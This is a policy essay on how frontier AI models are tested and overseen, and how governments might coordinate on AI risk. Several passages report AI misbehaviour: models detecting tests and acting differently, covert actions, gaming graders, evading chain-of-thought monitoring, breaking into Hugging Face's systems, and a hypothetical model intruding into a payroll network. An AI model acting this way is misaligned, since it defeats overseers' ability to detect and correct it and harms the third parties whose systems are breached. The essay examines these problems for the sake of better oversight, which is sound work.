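| Tough tests do not bring out subversion | Outside testers try to provoke it | The model acts the same way in tests and at work | Worse behaviour when nothing suggests a test |
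| The model has not tried it during internal use | Logs of the model's work | The logs are complete and somebody follows up suspicious entries | A break-in that the logs missed |
| Its reasoning would give it away | Monitors catch a model that researchers have told to misbehave | The written reasoning matches what drives the model's actions | Sabotage with harmless-looking reasoning |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model tends to subvert its controls and a 10% chance that monitors would miss the subversion. If these are unrelated, the chance of undetected subversion is 1%. But one flaw in training could teach the model both to cheat and to leave the cheating out of its written reasoning, and then the chance is close to 10%. Reviewers should look hardest for problems like this, which would invalidate several safety claims at once.

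A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod less than two years earlier. In an official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. People who set out to show that a product is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, so someone else should have the job of trying to disprove the claim.

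### What tests can't rule out

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from evaluations. To find out whether a model helps novices plan dangerous laboratory work, testers might recruit 200 untrained people and give half the model and the other half only a search engine. Specialists then grade the plans without knowing which people had the model. If 30 people succeed with the model and ten without it, the model has tripled the success rate. The testers should use a version without safeguards, because criminals may find a way to get around them, and should try hard to get the model to perform as well as it can.

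A model that does well on a test has the ability being tested. If it does badly, it may lack the ability, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have held back.

Rare behaviour is harder still to rule out. If a model sabotages 0.3% of its tasks, it will get through 1,000 tests without a single act of sabotage about 5% of the time:

0.997^1,000 ≈ 5%

If a model sabotages none of 1,000 test tasks, its true sabotage rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a model given a million tasks a week would sabotage 3,000 of them. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without sabotage, all of them similar to real work. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions "trans-scientific" if they sound factual but no practical experiment can answer them. One of his examples was the genetic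 effect of a very small dose of radiation, which would have taken eight billion mice to measure.

Some models recognise tests and change their behaviour, which makes the problem worse, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. In Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos, the model reportedly reasoned about whether it was being tested roughly 29% of the time. This leaves testers unsure which results to trust, even though the model may not have behaved differently in all those cases.

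In a 2025 experiment, Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly. Covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%, but the model also recognised tests more often, and covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed that recognition. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes later joint work in which models increasingly put their grader's preferences above users' instructions during reinforcement learning. Such a model could do very well in an evaluation by working out what the evaluator wants.

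Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This safeguard is getting weaker. OpenAI has acknowledged that its Astra model is harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring, according to a letter that the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published in September. Blumenthal asked why the company had released the model only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in came to light.

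Testers can partly avoid these problems by studying what models do outside tests. METR, a non-profit evaluator, plans to search the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them access to the records.

### Who does the testing

No testing body has the power to stop a release itself.

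| Body | What it can see | What it can do | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, in the US Commerce Department | Models that developers agree to share | Test and advise | $10 million a year |
| UK AISI, in the British government | Models that developers agree to share | Test, advise and publish | About eight times CAISSI's budget |
| METR | Whatever each developer allows | Test and publish, within agreed limits | Mostly donations |
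| Apollo Research | Whatever each developer allows | Test and publish, within agreed limits | Grants; it also markets a monitoring tool |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published research | Inform governments | Government support |

The budget figures come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). CAISI has little money and has had no stable leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now its acting director.

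Private evaluators have nevertheless produced some of the most useful public evidence. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in in August. In November, another report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, led to calls for new regulation. But evaluators that need a company's permission have to accept its terms.

On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to OpenAI. Ten days later OpenAI set out its principles for outside assessors. They include time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

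Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from their reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. They may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which gives readers at least a hint that evidence is missing.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter limits. Transluce's staff have six weeks, and OpenAI approves which of them take part and what they see. They will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars them from publishing any results about it. That is the most worrying restriction, because the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before any customer had used them. Transluce says its access isn't comparable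 to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that such assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The assessors still have much better access than outside testers usually get, and no law required OpenAI to provide it.

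Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk and can even halt a release. But the committee belongs to the same organisation as the company, and neither Congress nor the public will be able to check whether it acted on the findings.

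### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni also worked on. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

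The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and she reported the mistake within minutes.
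- Balesni had been trying to get companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

All three denied leaking information about Astra to the press. They argued that OpenAI was still writing its rules on working with outsiders during the investigation, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

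Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has good reason to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while meaning well. The researchers also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but six weeks later it announced new assessments with METR. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach, judged it and kept the evidence to itself. Even if all three dismissals were justified, an employee who later sees a danger may decide it is safer not to tell an outside assessor.

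### Reporting to the White House

Government testers can come under pressure too. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, two former government officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

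Critics worry that the White House could tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. While the reports stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a finding has been altered.

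CAISSI may have an innocent reason to keep a test secret, since publishing it might teach criminals something. It could still publish the date of each test, the general ability it covered and whether the model caused concern.

### When the company pays

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. These fees gave Andersen good reason not to upset Enron, which collapsed the next year in a huge accounting fraud.

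The accord's companies have to engage their own auditors by the end of December, so the same problem could soon arise in AI. Some evaluators avoid it by refusing payment. Transluce, for example, takes no money from OpenAI for its assessment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's findings, however, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

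Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to invite it back. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, and a harsh report might put that at risk. People also move between testing organizations and developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, and Wang led a team at UK AISI before returning to OpenAI. Such moves spread scarce knowledge, but a tester may go easy on a possible future employer. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

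### Protecting the people who check

Legislators could make access a right, as the EU already has on paper. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and may demand access to the model, including its source code. An American law could also cover unreleased models, raw chains of thought and private interviews with staff. Developers would object that every extra person with access makes theft easier. Evaluators can reduce that danger by working on the company's premises and computers, as OpenAI's assessors do, so that the weights never leave the company.

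Companies can also pay for oversight without choosing who does it. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and funded it with a levy on those companies. A CAISSI with UK AISI's budget would cost about $80 million a year. Split equally between five frontier developers, that is $16 million each, or 0.08% of a company's revenue if it takes in $20 billion. The levy has to be compulsory so that companies can't withhold the money when they dislike a result.

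Fixed terms would protect officials from dismissal less than they once did. Congress could give CAISSI's director a five-year term, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, whose term ran until June 2029. That year the Supreme Court also let him remove members of other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. Congress has more control over its own staff. The president can't dismiss the head of its audit office, the GAO, who serves for 15 years. A testing office there could investigate and publish, which might be enough for a body that only establishes facts. It couldn't order a company to stop, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

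Whistleblower protection matters most when formal checks have failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked companies not to retaliate against people who reveal risks after other channels fail. California's SB 53 now protects staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But SB 53 doesn't include private evaluators such as METR among the recipients, so an employee who told only METR would probably get no protection under it. Legislators could fix this by adding state-approved evaluators.

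### Acting when experts disagree

Even honest experts with full access to a model will sometimes disagree about how dangerous it is. Suppose a one-month delay would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The delay is worth it if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.2%. Six of ten experts put that chance at 0.05%, three at 1% and one at 5%. The median estimate is 0.05%, which favours release, but the mean is 0.83%, which favours delay.

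If the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the mean, because the median ignores how large the minority thinks the danger is. Here the regulator should delay even if it leaves out the highest estimate, because the mean is still about 0.37%. In cases where one very high estimate does change the answer, the regulator should find out why that expert disagrees before relying on either figure.

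The month is also more useful if somebody uses it to investigate the disagreement. If the six calmer experts trust a monitor and the other four don't, testers can secretly instruct a copy of the model to misbehave and see whether the monitor notices. Both groups should say beforehand which result would change their minds, because otherwise either could explain the result away.

An official may still overrule the experts, but should have to do it in public. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration asked 11 outside advisers whether the main trial offered as evidence for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab showed that it worked. None voted yes, but the agency approved the drug in 2021. Because the vote was public, everyone could see that the agency had overruled its advisers. Three advisers resigned, and Congress investigated.

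American courts have sometimes let regulators act before the science is settled. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, although scientists disagreed about how much harm the lead in exhaust fumes did. A manufacturer of lead additives sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule by five votes to four, because Congress had told the agency to act against danger and had not required proof of harm. By 1980 the average lead level in Americans' blood had fallen by more than a third.

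Four years after the lead ruling, however, the Supreme Court struck down a strict limit on benzene in workplaces because the safety agency hadn't first shown that the existing risk was significant. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a 1 in a billion chance of death clearly wouldn't count as significant, but that a reasonable person might well think 1 in 1,000 did. Most risk estimates for a particular AI model would probably fall between those figures. If Congress doesn't say how much risk is too much and how certain a regulator must be before acting, judges will have to decide both.

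## What would governments have to agree with one another?

Even if Congress gave an American regulator every power it could, the regulator would have no authority over a model that DeepSeek trains in China. Suppose American developers create 70% of the danger from frontier AI. Rules that removed 80% of that danger would cut the world's total by 56%. They would be well worth having, but they couldn't reduce the 30% that comes from elsewhere.

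Strict national rules may also push developers abroad. Shipowners have long registered their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid stricter rules at home. An AI company would find it harder to move because it needs a great deal of electricity and staff willing to relocate. Any country where it sells its model can also still apply its own rules. But the company can rent computing abroad without moving its staff, and a developer that gives away its model's weights doesn't depend on any one market.

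The harm doesn't stay in one country either. A virus made with a model's help would also spread through countries that had banned the model.

### Does restraint hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to American restraint is that Chinese developers would use the time to catch up. The world would then get its most powerful AI from an authoritarian government and might be no safer. President Trump made a commercial version of this argument in September, when he said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

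America's lead over China is short enough that losing it is a serious objection to pausing alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that two recent Chinese models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the United States stopped for a year and China didn't, Chinese models would probably overtake American ones at hacking. A 30-day review before each release would shorten the lead by much less. Every model would come out a month late, but the delays wouldn't add up as long as developers kept working on the next model during the review.

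The objection also applies to one country slowing down alone, whereas an agreement would slow both. Some precautions, such as securing model weights against theft, protect the lead by making it harder for a rival to copy them. If the main danger is loss of control, building the system first would do little to protect Americans, because a system that nobody can stop would harm them whoever had built it.

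Talks can be useful even if the American and Chinese governments distrust each other. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China would learn about American models too, so negotiators would have to be careful about what they shared. The hardest problem is that China might sign an agreement and then cheat, and Chinese officials worry that the United States might do the same.

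### Five possible agreements

The table runs from the weakest agreement to the strongest.

| Agreement | What governments must verify | How | What would slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | That both sides get similar results for the same model | Both test a model with published weights | Models that only one side can see |
| Incident notification | That each side reports its serious incidents | Whistleblowers, victims, outside researchers, spies | Incidents that stay inside one company or army |
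| Common prohibitions | That nobody builds or uses AI for the banned purpose | Tests of models on sale, whistleblowers | Secret military use |
| Limits on training computation | How many chips exist, where they are and what they are doing | Chip registries, inspections, power monitoring, records kept by the chips | Small hidden clusters, better training methods |
| A halt to superintelligence development | All of the above, and what researchers are working on | The same methods, plus interviews with researchers | Ideas, and experiments on a few chips |

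Governments can easily agree on shared testing methods because neither side gives up anything valuable. Shared methods still matter because small differences in how a test is run can change the score, as several national institutes found when they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 together in 2024. Two governments that disagree about a model should at least know that they measured the same thing. However, a good test of whether a model can help make a virus may contain dangerous information, so rivals would probably share the method and keep the questions secret.

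The Chernobyl accident shows why governments might want a duty to report incidents. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification within five months. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would release no radiation for other countries to detect, so a duty to report AI incidents would depend much more on honesty.

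A hotline also works only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

Some prohibitions are in each country's own interest. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check the other's launch systems, but neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war. A ban on publishing the weights of models that can help make biological weapons would be much easier to check, since anybody can download a published model and test it. A published model can't be recalled, so the ban would have to work by deterring the next developer.

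### Counting and watching chips

A limit on training computation starts with a registry. Chip factories would report the serial number of every advanced chip, and owners would report each sale, move and disposal. Inspectors wouldn't need to look at every chip. If a data centre had declared 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them were missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one gap 95% of the time:

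1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Chips that left the factory before the registry began are harder to find. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, over four times the number needed to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations within three months.

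Electricity use could reveal a large hidden cluster. The 32,000 chips needed for that training run would draw roughly 45 megawatts with cooling, nearly as much as 40,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the cooling equipment, and a power company will notice the demand. But to hide it, a government could put the cluster next to an aluminium smelter that uses ten times as much power, or split it between ten sites.

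A count of chips doesn't reveal whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out:

1. Each chip occasionally records a short fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
2. The owner gives inspectors a record of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors rerun a few random pieces of the training and check that the results match the fingerprints.

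No government has used this method on a large scale. Developers would worry about their trade secrets, and a government that controls the building might tamper with the chips.

Whistleblowers could reveal violations that monitoring equipment doesn't detect, though perhaps not soon enough. The first senior scientist to defect and describe the huge Soviet biological weapons programme did so in 1989, 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect.

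### When does cheating pay?

A government is likely to keep an agreement if:

chance of detection × penalty > expected gain

Suppose a secret training run would bring a country $100 billion, and sanctions for cheating would cost it $200 billion. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected penalty is $60 billion, so the country still gains by cheating. To deter it, inspectors would have to raise the chance of detection above 50%, or other governments would have to raise the penalty above about $333 billion.

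This assumes that other governments can still punish a country that cheats when they discover it. They may not be able to if the project produces an AI that can disable their weapons and computer networks. Suppose a secret project would be worth $10 trillion to the country that completes it. If other governments catch it in time, they shut it down and impose a $2 trillion penalty. They have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, and then need four months to agree on a response and carry it out, so a discovery in the project's last four months comes too late to stop it.

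| Length of the project | Chance of discovery in time | Cheat's expected result | Monthly chance of discovery needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 88% | −$0.5 trillion | 9% |
| 12 months | 57% | +$3.2 trillion | 20% |
| 6 months | 19% | +$7.7 trillion | 59% |
| 4 months | 0% | +$10 trillion | No chance is high enough |

Bigger penalties don't help much with fast projects. To deter the six-month project without better monitoring, the penalty would have to be about $43 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Agreeing on the response in advance would help more. If governments needed one month to respond instead of four, their chance of stopping the six-month project in time would rise from 19% to 41%.

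Sabotage, which Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors expect great powers to threaten, might be faster still. But if monitors raised a false alarm in 2% of months, an innocent country would be accused two or three times in ten years, and sabotage in response to one of those accusations could start a war. An agreement should therefore allow an urgent inspection after an alarm and before any punishment.

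The gain also depends on what the cheating government believes. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that its own project will escape its control, and counts that as a $25 trillion loss. The project is then worth:

70% × $10 trillion − 30% × $25 trillion = −$0.5 trillion

A government convinced that the danger is real wouldn't cheat on an agreement even if nobody were watching. Persuading governments of the danger can therefore partly replace inspections, although a government that is convinced today may change its mind or get a new leader.

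### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. On 24 September, shortly before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave AI as it was. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). At the summit, Xi urged Trump to support safeguards, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

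The summit still produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the U.S. and China to warn each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", as Trump does. The Chinese statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, still called it AI. That difference is harmless, but the agreement has more serious gaps. Neither government has said which incidents would require a warning, and by mid-November neither had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

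The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expects the United States and China to share good practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement, only Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. That same week, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents expect to meet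 again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

So the two governments have accepted in principle the two weakest agreements in the table, but nobody outside those governments can tell whether either agreement would work. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the new working groups were still important because they could stop disputes from escalating. The groups also give each side people who know whom to call on the other.

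China already has some of the rules that an agreement would need. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. The assessment mostly covers political and other forbidden content, and it doesn't apply to models that a company uses only for its own research. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body published the second version of a national AI safety framework, which lists loss of control and help with biological weapons among the risks. The framework is only guidance, but China could add tests for those risks to its existing assessments without creating a new agency.

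### The dispute over British testing

Even close allies have struggled to share access to models. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that one official also justified the request by saying "Because they're American companies".

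Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to them.

The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By then, Britain was preparing to call for international regulation of AI (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

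The American request was partly sensible, because a model that is very good at hacking may find flaws in American systems, and every extra government with access makes a leak more likely. But UK AISI has more money and experience than its American counterpart, so excluding it probably meant missing some dangers. The dispute also showed that Britain's access is insecure. American companies let British testers see their models voluntarily, and one request from the American government stopped that. A short agreement could fix this by letting both institutes test a model at the same time, under the same security rules.

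If the United States hesitates to share a model with Britain, it is even less likely to share one with China. Any agreement with China would therefore have to rely on inspections that reveal very little about the models.

### What the UN and the testing network do

UK AISI belongs to a network of national testing bodies, along with its counterparts in the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and several other countries. The members run joint tests and compare methods, but they can't require a developer to do anything, and China isn't a member.

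The United Nations includes nearly every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report every year on the opportunities and risks of AI, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to govern it. Governments scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The panel can't make rules, and its work excludes military AI, where an arms race would be most dangerous.

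The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Five months earlier, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. The panel could still be useful, because a government that won't accept rules from the UN may accept evidence from its own scientists on the panel.

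### An agency, certificates or a ban

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most capable AI projects. The agency could inspect these projects, require audits and limit how developers used their models. The nuclear agency opened in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, so governments would need to start early. An agency for AI would also depend on its most powerful members for access and money, and the United States currently opposes anything of the kind.

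Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's regulator enforced common standards. Members would refuse to buy products containing AI from uncertified countries or to sell them AI chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. In 2021 the United States decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards, and Mexican airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until 2023, when Mexico had fixed the problems. The threat of exclusion works well on a country that needs access to a larger market. It would be much less effective against the United States or China, because other countries would find it very hard to stop trading with either.

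The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.
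- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need monitoring.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must register it and keep it at a monitored site.
- Research that would bring superintelligence closer, or make the treaty harder to verify, is illegal.

The chip limit is as low as 16 because of the limit on training. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, while 320 could do it in three months. Those 320 would use only about as much electricity as two large supermarkets, so inspectors couldn't rely on power bills to find them.

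The reason for the research ban is similar. If better methods tripled the usefulness of each operation every year, after five years a legal training run could produce a model that would take 2.4 × 10^26 operations today, which is above California's threshold for a frontier model.

But the research ban is also the hardest part to enforce or defend. Inspectors can count chips, but to catch a mathematician with a better training method they would have to watch what thousands of people read, write and discuss. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader argument that attempts to stop powerful AI from spreading need an implausible degree of international coordination and concentrate power in a few hands, which leaves society more fragile if the controls fail. That will convince someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, but someone who expects it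 within two or three years may reply that society can't adapt in that time.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, but governments could set up a chip registry without waiting for it. A registry would help enforce existing export rules now and save time if governments later agreed on a limit. Each year of delay makes it less useful, because more chips leave the factories without anyone recording where they go.

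## How would the actors handle one new model together?

Catching a dangerous model depends mostly on its developer, the testers and one national regulator, whatever governments agree among themselves. Suppose a large American company starts planning a frontier model in January 2027. It has signed the White House accord, sells its models in Europe and earns enough to fall under the state laws. Training ends in May, staff start using the model on 1 June, and the company hopes to release it in mid-July.

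| Stage | Who decides today, and on what evidence | Deadline today | Who can overrule the company | Under rules as strict as a reactor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, January | Executives, from forecasts of cost and ability | None in the US; two weeks to notify the EU | Its board | No training until the regulator approves the security and testing plans |
| Training, February to May | Executives, from tests of half-trained versions | None | Its board | Resident inspectors watch, and the regulator can order a halt |
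| Use inside the company, from 1 June | Executives, from the company's own tests | A risk summary to California, normally every three months | Its board; the Commerce Department might bar foreign staff | No use until the regulator finds that the model meets agreed criteria |
| Testing, June | The company chooses outside testers; the NSA decides whether its review covers the model | Up to 30 days, if the company takes part | Nobody can make it take part | The regulator chooses the testers, and the company must show that the model is safe |
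| Release, July | Executives, from the test results | A public safety report by the day of release | The Commerce Department might bar foreign users | No release without approval; the company can go to court |
| Serious incident, September | The company's engineers, from its logs | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; 72 hours in New York | Courts; the Commerce Department, as above | A report within an hour; the regulator can order a shutdown |

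EU officials may be the first government employees to hear of the model. Under the AI Act, a company has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will cross the EU's compute threshold. The United States had a similar rule until President Trump repealed it in January 2025.

American practice differs most from nuclear licensing when staff start using the model. A reactor's danger starts with the fuel, so its owner needs the NRC's approval before loading it, months before the plant sells electricity at full power. A model can do harm as soon as it exists, so an equally strict AI rule would require the main approval before 1 June rather than before the release in July.

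### If the model passes

On 1 June the company gives the model to the NSA, CAISSI and UK AISI. The testers find some ways around its safeguards, and the company fixes them. This kind of testing and fixing already works fairly well. UK AISI's testers got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The testers routinely share such findings so that companies can strengthen their systems. Trusted partners get the model on 1 July, and the public gets it two weeks later.

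A pass would be more convincing if outside experts had checked the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and don't rely on developers for funding. The agencies would still make the final decision.

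Under the strict rules, the same model would come out later. If the regulator took 30 days before training, 30 before internal use and 30 before trusted partners got the model, the public would get it in mid-September. The wait before internal use would probably harm the company most, because its staff use each model to help build the next.

Suppose that on 20 September the model, working for a customer, breaks into a payroll company's network to look for a missing file. Nobody is hurt, so the developer could argue that California's law doesn't require a report. Officials might first hear about it from the payroll company. A reactor's operator, by contrast, must tell the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and has four or eight hours to report many lesser events. A few hours can matter with AI too. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging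 Face break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### If testers find a dangerous ability

In the other branch, an outside evaluator discovers on 15 June that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The public version will have filters to block such requests. But for two weeks, 3,000 employees have been using a version without filters, because filters get in the way of research.

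The evaluator tells the company's safety team that day. A careful company would limit the model to the few people working on the problem, search its logs for anyone who had asked about viruses, and warn CAISSI. It should also inform the auditor and the board committee the accord calls for. A company worried about losing its lead might improve the filters while letting staff keep using the model, and release it in August.

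OpenAI faced a similar choice with Astra. In September it said that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, but that it would soon release the model widely and at first limit the most powerful of those abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). That compromise is reasonable for hacking because defenders need good tools, but far fewer people need help making biological viruses. Limits on customers also don't restrict the version that employees use.

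The warning could get lost in at least four places:

1. **Between the company and the evaluator.** The company might let the evaluator test only the filtered version. The evaluator could then truthfully report that this version was safe, while employees went on using the other one.
2. **Between the evaluator and the government.** No federal law requires the evaluator to tell an official, and its contract may forbid it. California might learn of the danger only from the company's next risk summary, up to three months later, because a test result isn't an incident.
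3. **Between agencies.** The NSA's review covers only models that are very good at hacking. If this one isn't, CAISSI is the natural place to send the warning, but CAISSI can't stop anything.
4. **Between the testers and the people in charge.** CAISSI seems to have tested Fable days before the government forced it offline in June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but its results apparently had little influence. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision instead.

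The White House has become more closely involved since then, which might help with the last problem if test results reach powerful people sooner. Its involvement could also make it less clear who is in charge. Reuters relayed a report that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to manage CAISSI jointly with him.

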